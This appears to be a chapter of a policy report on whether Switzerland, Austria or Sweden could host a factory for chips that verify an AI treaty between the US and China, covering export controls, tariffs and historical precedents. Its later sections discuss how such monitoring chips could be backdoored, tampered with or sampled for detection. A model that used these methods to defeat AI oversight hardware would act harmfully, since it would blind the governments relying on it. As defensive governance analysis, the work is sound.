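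A country that distrusts Switzerland's other customers may see an advantage in equal treatment. If Switzerland refuses all belligerents alike, the buyer at least knows that in a war its enemy will not get Swiss weapons either. A supplier that helps its friends in wartime offers no such assurance. In March 2026 Switzerland stopped new licences for its second-largest customer, which was also the most powerful country in the world, and this is good evidence that it meant what it said.

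Russia stopped regarding Switzerland as neutral because of the sanctions and gave it little credit for treating both sides equally on arms exports. A rival judges a country's conduct as a whole, and the arms rules covered only a small part of Swiss trade with the two sides.

The revised Act also makes Swiss impartiality harder to believe. The 36 partner states are all Western or on good terms with the West, and they do not include Russia or China. In a war between the United States and China, the law of neutrality would still require Switzerland to treat both sides equally when exporting goods that mattered to the fighting. But Swiss officials would start from a presumption in favour of licensing exports to the United States and a ban on exports to China. China would have to trust them to decide correctly and impartially which goods mattered.

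## Rules on chips and AI technology in Switzerland, Austria and Sweden today

Most chips, and the machines that make them, are dual-use goods rather than war materiel, so looser rules apply to them. When Switzerland stopped licensing new arms exports to the United States during the Iran war, it still allowed dual-use exports in principle, under closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Walder Wyss' *Newsletter No. 225* (2026).

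In each of the three countries, a national authority decides whether a chip, a chip-making machine or an AI accelerator (a processor built for AI work) may leave the country. The authority is SECO in Switzerland, the economics ministry in Austria and the Inspectorate of Strategic Products in Sweden. BAZG's *SECO* (2026), a November notice from the Swiss customs office, still directs exporters to SECO. These authorities rule on individual exports, but other governments strongly influence which goods need a licence.

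### The Wassenaar Arrangement and Russia's veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, write those lists into their own laws and each decide which exports to license. Members can no longer block each other's sales, as they could under CoCom. Switzerland, Austria and Sweden all belong, so they now vote on the lists, which they could not do during the Cold War. SECO leads the political and technical negotiations for Switzerland, according to its *Export Controls of Industrial Goods*.

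Russia is also a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose control lists can change only by consensus. Baker McKenzie's *Swiss government announces amendment of dual-use goods control lists* explains that Russia and some other countries have blocked proposed updates since the West imposed sanctions over Ukraine. Members of Wassenaar and the other control regimes still made some decisions in 2024, but the blocked updates kept much of the newest technology off the lists. The Netherlands, France, Italy and Spain responded by adopting national lists.

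This reduced the value of the neutrals' vote. A Swiss delegate can still veto a change to the Wassenaar list but cannot stop a group of Western countries from agreeing on stricter controls outside Wassenaar.

### Switzerland follows its trading partners

The Swiss government decided to join this group on 13 December 2024, when it told its economics department to bring the Swiss list "back into line with those of important partner countries" (Swiss Federal Council, *Export controls*, 2024). It adopted the new controls on 2 April 2025, and they took effect on 1 May (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods*, 2025).

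The additions cover quantum computers, the refrigeration systems and amplifiers they need, technology for making advanced chips, computers that contain such chips, and some industrial 3D printing. Baker McKenzie reports that the department drew up the list in coordination with Switzerland's main trading partners, so the Swiss may have had some influence over it, whereas they had none over the CoCom list they copied in the 1980s.

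The government could do this without a new law. The Swiss *Federal Act on the Control of Dual-Use Goods* allows it to adopt international controls that are not legally binding if "Switzerland's most important trading partners" also support them. The Embargo Act contains a similar condition for sanctions.

A Swiss company that wants to export an AI computer first checks whether sanctions or the War Materiel Act apply. It then checks whether the annexes to the Goods Control Ordinance list the computer under an export control number. If they do, the company needs a licence from SECO. SECO's *Classification of Industrial Goods* also describes a "catch-all" rule, under which an unlisted product may need a licence if its intended use is dangerous. The ordinance also covers some products because they contain listed parts.

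SECO tells exporters that many other countries, including the EU's members, use the same control numbers as Switzerland. The shared numbers save companies a lot of work and make it easy for foreign officials to see where Swiss controls are weaker than their own. In 1951, the Americans needed weeks of questioning to find that out.

### Austria and Sweden under EU rules

Austria and Sweden apply the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, whose Annex I is a common list of controlled products. Anyone who exports a listed product from the EU needs a licence, and the exporter's national authorities usually decide whether to grant it. Austrian officials can therefore refuse a licence to export a listed chip-making machine to China, but they cannot remove the machine from the list.

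The European Commission updates the list, and the European Parliament and the member governments have two months to object. The update that took effect in November 2025 included items that the EU's members supported but on which the international regimes had not reached unanimity, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The EU could thus control these items despite the Russian veto, and Austria and Sweden took part in the decision.

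Another update took effect on 20 November 2026. It added equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips, and for depositing the metals molybdenum and ruthenium. It also extended the entries on integrated circuits, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from AEB, which sells export-control software.

Member states may also keep national lists. Sweden introduced one on 1 November 2025 with Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2000:1217) om kontroll av produkter* (2025), a government ordinance. It required a licence for AI accelerators that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting volatile memory, and had a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000.

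To calculate total processing performance, an exporter multiplies the trillions of operations that each processor on the chip can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with, then adds up the results. The ordinance gives the example of a chip with two processors, each capable of 200 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400

That chip is over the limit. A small treaty chip that only recorded what a larger processor was doing might perform 2 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and score 16. It would not need a licence under this entry, though the EU's entries on information security might still cover it.

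The knowledge needed to make such a chip could be harder to export than the chip. The Swedish list also covered masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography and technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the most advanced chips. The controlled technology included the recipes for individual production steps.

Sweden also controlled exports of certain electron microscopes for imaging chips, and of software that reconstructs a chip's layout from the images. A government that suspected a hidden circuit in a treaty chip would want tools like these to look for it. To examine the chip at home with Swedish equipment, it would need a Swedish export licence.

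An EU member may apply another member's national control list to its own exports. In July 2026 the Commission published a compilation of lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The Dutch list mainly covers chip-making equipment, and the Finnish list mainly covers high-performance chips. Austria could apply either list without drafting its own. Sweden's list was not included, possibly because the EU's common list had absorbed much of it.

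Austria and Sweden have stricter rules than several larger countries for products that are not on export-control lists. EU law requires a licence for an unlisted product if the exporter knows, or officials have warned, that it is meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Austria and Sweden also require one if the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. Germany, France and the Netherlands do not, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026). In the 1980s, by contrast, the Americans regarded Austria as one of the easiest places in Europe to smuggle a computer through.

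In February 2026 an Austrian ministry proposed replacing the country's Foreign Trade Act with a "Security Export Act". The name was meant to emphasise security, but several of the changes would help exporters, according to a summary by the Austrian Parliament (2026). For example, officials could suspend a licence where they now have to revoke it. Companies passing on dual-use goods would have to alert the buyer, a milder form of the duty that Austria introduced under American pressure in 1985.

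The EU's licence requirements still leave room for a large trade with China, a rival of the United States. The Americans tried to deny the neutrals this kind of trade in 1951. China was the largest buyer of the EU's licensed dual-use exports in 2024, with 25 percent of their value, ahead of the United States with 21 percent. Member states refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026). These figures cover all dual-use goods, and governments are probably much more cautious about the most advanced chip technology.

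### The American AI chip tiers of January 2025

The United States may claim a say in where a product goes if it contains American technology, even when Austria or Sweden has licensed its export. The neutrals also depend on the United States for AI chips. Swissinfo reported in January 2025 that no other country came close to producing the latest generation.

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published a rule that sorted countries into tiers. It exempted 18 countries, including Sweden but not Switzerland or Austria, from most of its restrictions. Switzerland fell into the second tier, where the rule would limit how much computing power a country could import. Countries such as China and Russia already faced severe restrictions or bans.

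Neutrality does not explain the tiers, since neutral Ireland was exempt and the NATO members Poland and Portugal were not. Sweden's recent entry into NATO may still have helped it. The Swiss could not work out why the United States had left them off its list of close allies. They had adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia three years earlier and were already preparing controls on advanced chips.

The two Swiss federal institutes of technology were dismayed because they needed the chips for research. Guy Parmelin, the economics minister, said he would try to get the decision overturned. He pointed out that the institutes also produced innovations the Americans needed, and that cutting them off would be "an own goal for the US", Swissinfo reported. Switzerland had bargained in the same way in 1917, when it reminded its suppliers that they needed Swiss francs. But American companies could do without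 Swiss research for much longer than Germany could without foreign currency.

Parmelin's argument was never really tested, because the new administration began to withdraw the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to take effect. The administration told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The withdrawal applied to every country, so Swiss lobbying can have played at most a small part.

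The tiers lasted four months and stopped hardly any chips. But the United States had put Switzerland in a lower class than Sweden or Ireland without accusing it of anything or changing American law, and a future administration could do so again. A sudden limit of this kind would be far more dangerous for a chip factory that needs American design software and machines than it was for two universities.

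### A 39 percent tariff

On 7 August 2025 the United States imposed an additional 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods, one of the highest rates for any country. The rate for Liechtenstein, which shares a customs area with Switzerland, was 15 percent, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *US-Switzerland-Liechtenstein Framework Announced to Lower Reciprocal Tariffs* (2025).

In 1951 the United States had pressured Switzerland by withholding goods its factories needed. The tariff instead made Swiss goods, including those with no strategic importance, harder to sell in the United States. It also had no connection with the law of neutrality, which doesn't require countries to keep tariffs low on a neutral's goods.

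Parmelin flew to Washington, and on 14 November the two governments and Liechtenstein published a joint statement. The United States intended to lower the tariff on most goods to 15 percent, the rate it applied to the EU, and to cap its separate tariffs on Swiss semiconductors at the same level. Switzerland would continue to charge no duties on American industrial goods and would extend this to American seafood and some farm products. It would also encourage its companies to invest at least 200 billion dollars in the United States over five years, a third of it by the end of 2026. The United States would consider whether Switzerland had done enough to secure these investments when setting its tariffs.

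### Export controls and neutrality in the joint statement

The official text, SECO's *Joint Statement on a Framework for a United States* (2025), also has a section on economic security, in which the three countries agreed that effective enforcement of sanctions served their shared interests. They intended to "strengthen existing cooperation with regard to U.S. export controls and sanctions". Switzerland would also cooperate with the United States on reviewing foreign investments, including on national security grounds, and on the "non-market policies of third countries". The statement does not name China, but American officials commonly use this phrase to refer to China's policies.

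None of this is legally binding. Simon Evenett, a professor at the business school IMD in Lausanne, counted the word "intention" 46 times in the version the White House published. The passage on export controls was a small part of a text about tariffs, investment and product standards, so export controls were probably not the reason for the tariff.

The wording still worried the Swiss press because it refers to American controls rather than shared ones. The *SonntagsZeitung* asked Parmelin whether Switzerland would now have to adopt American sanctions. He said no, adding that "Switzerland is under no obligation," according to Swissinfo's *Swiss press question concessions in US tariff deal*. He said Washington might one day ask it to do so, for example if there were a problem with a bank, but Switzerland would examine the request and decide independently. He had already insisted that the deal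 contained no concessions affecting neutrality, as Le News' *Switzerland wins deal to cut US tariffs* (2025) reported.

Parmelin was right about the legal position, but the Embargo Act would let the government adopt many American sanctions, because the United States surely counts as one of Switzerland's most important trading partners. If Washington asked Switzerland to join specific sanctions and threatened a higher tariff, Swiss ministers could agree without asking parliament to change the law.

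In December 2025 the Swiss government drafted instructions for talks with the United States on a binding trade agreement. The Federal Council's *Draft negotiating mandate for a trade agreement with the USA* (2025) directs negotiators to "build on existing cooperation" on investment, export controls and sanctions. It also states that Swiss sovereignty and neutrality "remain intact", and that Switzerland should keep its freedom of action towards other important trading partners. It does not explain which should take priority if closer cooperation on American controls conflicted with that freedom.

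So far they have not had to choose in public. On 29 June 2026 the Swiss government announced how it would implement more of the joint statement. The Swiss Federal Council's *Declaration by Switzerland* (2026) lists four fields: product testing bodies, car standards, medical devices and public procurement. It does not list export controls, sanctions or investment screening. But talks on a binding agreement were continuing, according to the Council's *US tariffs* (2026), and the government's mandate includes all three subjects.

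Switzerland kept its oral agreement of 1951 secret to protect its neutrality. The promise it published in 2025 is much vaguer, and Switzerland maintained that its neutrality was unaffected. The passage about American export controls is on a Swiss government website, so Chinese officials can read it and don't have to guess at a secret arrangement, as the Poles did with Sweden.

### More tariffs, and a deal with China

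Switzerland's tariff remained unsettled after the joint statement. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against the emergency powers on which President Trump had based many of his tariffs. The administration introduced a new base tariff, and the Swiss Federal Council announced in *Negotiations on a trade agreement between Switzerland and the USA to continue* (2026) that Switzerland would keep negotiating.

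On 11 and 12 March the United States opened two investigations into Swiss trade practices, one into excess industrial capacity and the other into imports made with forced labour, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *US additional tariffs* (2026). The forced-labour investigation led to a 12.5 percent tariff on most Swiss goods in late July. The tariff on comparable EU goods was 2.5 percentage points lower, according to the industry association Swissmem, quoted in Le News' *America imposes new 12.5% tariff on Swiss goods* (2026).

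In late November the US trade representative proposed duties of up to 15 percent on goods from Switzerland and 13 other economies because of excess capacity. It accused Switzerland of, among other things, keeping its currency undervalued, although the franc had risen by about 20 percent against the dollar in ten years. Le News' *America to raise tariffs on Swiss imports to 15%* (2026) reported that Swiss officials rejected the accusations but assumed that the proposal stayed within the 15 percent ceiling agreed a year earlier. The proposal would also end Switzerland's disadvantage against EU competitors.

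Swiss exports have suffered less than might be expected from a 39 percent tariff. In the second quarter of 2026, before the 12.5 percent tariff, Swiss exports to the United States rose by more than 21 percent. Companies may still be discouraged from long-term investments such as factories, because they cannot know which rate they will pay when production starts.

Switzerland has meanwhile improved its access to the Chinese market. In August 2026 it reached a deal with China that will remove tariffs on 99.8 percent of Swiss exports after transition periods, according to Swissinfo's *Deal reached to abolish nearly all tariffs on Swiss exports to China* (2026). Its promise to work with Washington on the policies of third countries did not prevent the deal. But a chip equipment maker in Zurich still needs an export licence from SECO to sell its machines in China, and perhaps Washington's agreement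 as well.

### Sweden after joining NATO

Sweden's entry into NATO in March 2024 changed its defense obligations more than its export rules. It must now treat an armed attack on the United States or any other ally in Europe or North America as an attack on itself. NATO does not license exports, so Swedish companies still apply for licenses to the same Swedish officials under the same EU regulation.

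Membership doesn't seem to explain Sweden's controls on advanced chips either, because neutral Switzerland introduced similar ones in May 2025, six months earlier. Both countries were responding to the deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement and to their trading partners' control lists.

Sweden's entry into NATO matters much more to a country that had relied on Swedish neutrality. If the United States and China had chosen Sweden in 2021 as the site of a chip factory they both trusted, they would have been relying on a policy that was almost 190 years old and that the government had no plans to give up. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022 and became a member in March 2024. A chip factory takes several years to build and can run for decades, so this one might barely have started production when Sweden became a military ally of the United States.

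China could not have stopped this by appealing to a treaty, because Sweden's neutrality was only a policy. Austria and Switzerland would need longer to give up their permanent neutrality, which would give a treaty partner more warning. But both may still do so unilaterally, so a country that wanted a guarantee for the life of the factory would need a separate agreement.

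## What a neutral host for treaty chips could and could not promise

A host state could promise the United States and China that its factory would keep delivering treaty chips, that it would treat both powers alike, and that nobody had tampered with the chips. Neutrality directly concerns only equal treatment, which the law of neutrality requires in wartime. Uninterrupted supply depends mostly on the foreign companies that sell the factory its machines and on the governments that license those sales. Assurance against tampering depends on who designed the chips, who had access to the production line, and what the tests can detect. A neutral country may admit both powers' inspectors more readily than either power would admit the other's, but the inspectors would still have to find any hidden circuit.

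### Proposals for neutral sites and shared factories

Researchers have proposed neutral sites and jointly supervised factories for verifying AI treaties, but generally as separate ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. Six would track chip production and three would inspect chip factories, but the comparison has no category for manufacture in a neutral country.

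The closest proposal is the neutral data centre described in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). Suppose China wants to prove that it trained an AI model within agreed limits, without showing the model to the Americans. Both governments would inspect the data centre's computers and share control of the building. China would send in encrypted records, American tests would run on them inside, and only the results would come out. Neither government would want to do this on the other's territory, where the local authorities could restrict staff and equipment and monitor signals leaving the building. Harack and colleagues therefore think a neutral state might be one of the best hosts. They add that having several sites in different countries would stop any one host from demanding concessions by threatening to close its site.

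A chip factory would face the same distrust. Harack and colleagues consider advanced chips very hard to verify unless rival states build them together. Engineers know of no way to image a chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, and testing one chip does not prove that the next is identical. But leading chip companies and their governments would probably resist joint supervision, because foreign inspectors might learn their trade secrets.

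Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how blocs could jointly supervise production of a "guarantee processor", a security chip that would sit beside an AI chip and check or enforce agreed rules. The factory's machines would, as far as possible, produce only the approved design unless an international body authorised a change. Each bloc would have somebody on site at all times. Finished chips would go at random to different testing centres not run by the manufacturer, and then at random to customers, so an attacker who had altered one batch could not predict who would receive it.

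This procedure does not require a neutral country. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), an earlier proposal for such devices, also based trust on open designs that anyone could audit and on protection against tampering by states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that states might have to evaluate chip designs together and test the finished chips.

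Aarne and Petrie would also test about one finished device in a thousand much more thoroughly. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the chance of picking at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent

With only ten altered chips, the chance would fall to about 1 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those ten, inspectors would have to test about 26 percent of all the chips, and the most thorough tests destroy the chips tested. These figures assume that inspectors recognise any altered chip they test. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful AI model from a protected system may require only one compromised device. Supervision during production therefore matters more than tests afterwards.

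### Alternatives to a neutral factory

The two powers might not need a shared factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own guarantee processor and that every device could contain both. All data would pass through the two processors, and the device would shut down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the American chip would then be useless without a matching one in the Chinese chip. They expect the duplication to add only modestly to the price, perhaps raising the cost of the guarantee processors from 5 to 10 percent of the price of the AI chip. But both sides would still have to trust the casing around the comparison mechanism, and either could sabotage the other's computers by building a chip that sometimes gave the wrong answer.

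Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, go further with a design that needs no processor trusted by both sides. Their device sits where a data centre connects to the outside world. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, for everything that enters or leaves, and sends the hashes to the inspecting country. An optical splitter, which contains no processor, lets the data centre's operator see exactly what the inspectors receive. The inspectors can later select hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one.

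This is a serious argument against building a neutral chip factory. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also cite a survey in which Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single technique can give enough assurance that a highly capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip. For example, an attacker can alter the impurities that control a transistor without changing its visible layout.

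The device has a narrower purpose than a chip inside every server. It stops an operator from secretly sending out the results of a forbidden computation, but does not directly prevent the computation. Somebody must also guard the building against hidden connections, and the checks need a second secure facility. The design therefore weakens the case for a neutral factory more than the case for a neutral data centre.

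A shared factory would still be useful for chips that come from a supplier the inspecting country distrusts and operate inside the other country's computers, a difficult case that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) helps to identify. A country that runs its own monitoring equipment can buy it from suppliers it trusts, or compare devices from several suppliers. A neutral factory could make chips for the difficult case, but not soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop meters that count a chip's computations, and another four years to deploy them widely. Ansari also argues that the hardware should make tampering evident, since no design is likely to withstand every attack by a state.

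### How the atomic energy agency came to Vienna

Rival powers have agreed on a neutral site for sensitive technology before. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency for the peaceful use of atomic energy, and American experts dominated the negotiations that followed. Austria's ambassador in Washington, Karl Gruber, offered Vienna as the agency's seat in April 1956, six months after the last occupation troops had left his country. According to Rathkolb, Gruber hinted that the Hofburg and Schönbrunn palaces could provide office space.

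Austria needed more than its new neutrality to win the headquarters of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The British did not trust that neutrality, UN officials preferred Geneva, and Lewis Strauss, the head of the American atomic energy commission, reportedly wanted the agency in Washington. The State Department was undecided. In June 1956 Austria signed an agreement with the United States to exchange information on atomic energy, and later that year it secured the agency's first general conference for Vienna.

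Early in 1957 UN officials and the Soviet Union leaned towards moving that conference to Geneva, which would probably have made the city the permanent seat. Austrian diplomats stepped up their lobbying in the State Department, where two of the relevant officials had worked on Austria during the occupation. In July American experts made sure the plan for Vienna held, and in October the agency chose Vienna.

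The Soviet Union accepted the result and joined the agency. It also accepted an American, Sterling Cole, as the first director general, although many members wanted somebody from a neutral country. Gruber had hoped for the job, but the Americans had reserved it for themselves. Austria received the headquarters. In 1959 it also received 50 kilograms of uranium on loan and $350,000 towards a research reactor.

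Vienna thus needed active support from one superpower and acceptance from the other. A host for treaty chips would need the same, and its sponsor would probably expect something in return. The Soviet Union could tolerate American influence partly because membership in the agency let it follow the work from the inside. China would need at least as strong a position in any body that ran a chip factory.

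The comparison is less encouraging on supplies. The agency mainly needed offices, which Austria could provide in its palaces. But to make chips at Unterpremstätten in the 1980s, Austria had to accept American conditions on the technology.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss canton of Zug, sold cipher machines that governments used to protect their diplomatic and military messages. Boris Hagelin founded it in 1952 after moving his business from Sweden. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company and hid their ownership behind a legal structure in Liechtenstein. The BND left in the early 1990s and the CIA in 2018.

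More than 120 countries bought the company's machines over the decades. The intelligence services had weakened the encryption in many of the machines so that the services could read customers' messages. Some friendly governments received secure models, so a government that examined one of those would have learned nothing about the machines in another country's embassies.

Customers had reason to be suspicious long before they had proof. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. The Swiss federal police then investigated claims that the machines were rigged, but found no proof. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF used an internal CIA history to reveal who had owned the company.

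In November 2020, the Swiss parliament's Control Delegation, which oversees the intelligence services, reported that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. The Swiss service later worked with the Americans and also benefited from the secret. The delegation considered this cooperation lawful, but criticised the service for not informing the Swiss government until late 2019. It also held the government partly responsible for the exports.

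The company's Swiss address helped it sell rigged hardware, because customers assumed that a company from a neutral country had no reason to spy on them. The Soviet Union and China never bought from it. They suspected it had ties to the West, so China would probably not accept a Swiss location as evidence that a treaty chip can be trusted.

Unlike Crypto AG's customers, both powers could examine a treaty factory's design and watch its production. A treaty could also require the factory to disclose its owners and forbid the host's intelligence service from helping either power. But Swiss intelligence kept its knowledge of Crypto AG from the public for 27 years, so a ban that nobody could check would offer little assurance.

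### Machines, spare parts and materials

If a factory near Zurich made a small monitoring chip for the United States and China, its planners would have good reason to choose an old production process. Harack and colleagues note that engineers can reliably image simple, single-layer chips with large features. An older process would also avoid the need for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But the chip would be slower, and might be able to sample but not fully examine the traffic on a connection between AI servers, which Baker and colleagues put at around 100 gigabytes a second.

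Even an old production line needs foreign machines, chemicals and maintenance engineers. The United States could delay these, as it delayed Swiss imports in 1951. Spare parts on site would help the factory keep running through a delay of several months, but some chemicals do not last much longer than that, and the factory would still need visiting engineers.

A stock of finished chips would be more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If one monitoring chip served eight of them, the treaty would need about 2.5 million monitoring chips. If each wafer yielded 200 working chips, the factory would need to process about 12,600 wafers. At 5,000 wafers a month, it could finish in less than three months.

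The factory could therefore make most of the chips before either power had a strong reason to interfere, and store them under both powers' seals. This would make it less dependent on its suppliers, but it would still need them to make chips for new data centres, and it might need them to replace the entire stock if somebody found a serious flaw in the design.

A treaty might also make chipmaking equipment harder to obtain. The commentary on *Article VI* of a draft AI treaty recommends stricter limits on this equipment than on chips, because a country could join, build up its own production and then withdraw. A treaty with such limits would need an explicit exception for the neutral factory. An international body could own the factory's equipment, so the host would have no right to keep it after leaving the agreement.

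### Licences from both powers

Like the Austrian chip factory, the Zurich one could face licence conditions or long delays. American rules could cover its design software and many of its machines, and China could hold back rare earths and other materials whose export it licenses.

A Swiss address would not remove these controls. The association that maintains RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, moved from Delaware to Zurich in 2020 to avoid possible political interference. Swissinfo's *How Switzerland could shape the chip industry’s power balance* quotes the association's chief executive, Andrea Gallo, as saying it is "fully compliant with trade regulations in every country". In 2023 a committee of the US Congress nevertheless warned that China was using RISC-V to undermine American export controls.

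The association only publishes a standard, so it needs far fewer foreign supplies than a factory. Its work could still help the Zurich project, because a chip based on RISC-V would not need a licence for Intel's or Arm's instruction set. But the design software and production machines would still be subject to export controls.

The treaty could require both powers to issue, before construction began, licences for a fixed list of machines, parts, materials and software updates that would last for the life of the factory. A licence for anything new could take effect automatically after 15 working days unless the government gave a reason for refusing it. The United States adopted a similar rule for CoCom countries in 1985.

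Either power could still break its promise. A later act of Congress, for example, can override a treaty under American constitutional law. But the treaty could let one power suspend some of its obligations if the other withheld supplies from the factory. If Washington withheld supplies, it would then risk a dispute with Beijing as well as with Bern. Switzerland had some room to bargain in the First World War because both sides needed it, and this clause would recreate part of that position. The clause would work only while both powers wanted the treaty to survive.

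The factory's banks, insurers and carriers would need a separate exemption from secondary sanctions. Otherwise, the United States could honour every export licence and still prevent the factory from paying its suppliers.

### Inspectors inside the factory

Inspection is the easiest of these problems to solve by treaty. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code bars foreign officials from acting on Swiss territory without permission, but the Swiss government can give that permission. In the 1980s it refused permission for technology controls and, as the CIA reported, made checks itself when the Americans asked. Swiss checks would not satisfy China or the United States for treaty chips, since each would want to see the production line for itself.

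The Swiss resented the supervisory offices of the First World War because foreigners had imposed them and each office protected only one side's goods. A treaty could give American and Chinese inspectors equal rights in one building, with the Swiss parliament's consent and clear limits on where the inspectors could go.

Inspectors would need more than a right to enter, because a host can limit which people and equipment reach a site even if others control the building, as Harack and colleagues point out. The treaty would need to guarantee inspectors visas, customs clearance for their measuring instruments without long delays, and the right to take sample chips home. It would also have to protect them from prosecution under Article 273, on business secrets, for reporting what they had seen. The companies that supplied the machines would still worry about their own secrets, which is another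 reason to use an older process.

Each power should also certify the chips separately. American and Chinese laboratories would test their own random samples from every batch, and the factory would release the batch only after both had approved it. Neither power would have to trust the other's results or those of a Swiss laboratory. Each would have a veto over deliveries, so the treaty would need a deadline for objections and a procedure for repeating a disputed test with both sides present.

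With these rights, the two powers could learn much more about the factory than Crypto AG's customers knew about their supplier. They still could not be certain that every chip matched its approved design, because imaging and sampling would have the same limits in Zurich as anywhere else.

### Deliveries in a crisis

Suppose the United States and China quarrel over Taiwan but do not go to war. Washington asks Switzerland to stop sending monitoring chips to China and threatens a new tariff on Swiss watches and medicines. Neutrality law would not prevent the Swiss from agreeing, and after the 39 percent tariff of 2025 they would take the threat seriously.

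The treaty could oblige Switzerland to exempt the chips from any sanctions it adopted. Swiss ministers could then answer US pressure by saying the treaty left them no choice, but the exemption would not stop a US tariff. A US promise not to put any economic pressure on Switzerland would be too broad to enforce, since Washington could always give another reason for a tariff.

Rules on delivery would offer better protection. In 1944 the Americans tried to buy SKF's entire output of ball bearings to keep them from Germany. The treaty could prevent a similar purchase by fixing each power's share. It could also require the factory to send both shares at the same time, so a power that blocked its rival's chips would lose its own. This would deter a government that needed more chips, but not one that already had enough or wanted the treaty to fail.

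Switzerland itself could also cause the interruption. When Germany wanted to give Ukraine ammunition it had bought decades earlier, Swiss re-export rules blocked the transfer. The host should therefore give up any claim over a treaty chip after delivery. The two powers could still agree on their own limits, such as a ban on moving a chip from its registered data centre without telling the inspectors.

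### A war between the customers

If the United States and China went to war, the law of neutrality would apply directly to the factory. Swiss officials would have to decide whether the chips were relevant to the fighting. A chip that only recorded what an AI server did would probably not be. But if the server could not run without the chip, and either country's army used the server, there would be a strong case for treating the chip as relevant.

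A host that treated both powers equally might supply chips to neither. The two powers could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that the chips have no military use, or by taking enough of them into their own countries before a war. Switzerland could also issue export licences for the whole stock in peacetime. During the Iran war of 2026, it let American buyers keep using their existing arms licences after finding that the goods were irrelevant to the war, but it might not let buyers keep using licences for chips.

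EU sanctions apply directly in Austria. It could use its vote in Brussels to demand an exemption for treaty chips, but the other members would have to agree. Switzerland could adopt the same sanctions without the part that affected the factory. Either country would find it hard to make an exemption if its neighbours thought the chips were helping their enemy.

No clause could keep the roads and airports open if one side surrounded the country, as Germany and its allies did in 1940. The powers might also stop admitting each other's inspectors or abandon the treaty. Chips already installed could then keep recording, but it might be impossible to check their records.

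The host could also seize the factory, in war or in peace. Harack and colleagues assume that a host state could always physically do this at a neutral data centre, and they propose letting both powers erase or destroy the centre's computers. At the factory, each power could hold its own digital key, without which the machines would not run, and keep its own copy of the approved design. The powers could also insist that the host give several years' notice before leaving the agreement, long enough to equip a second factory in another country. If the second factory bought its machines from the same American, Dutch and Japanese companies, it would protect the powers against a change in Swiss policy but not against a refusal by those suppliers.
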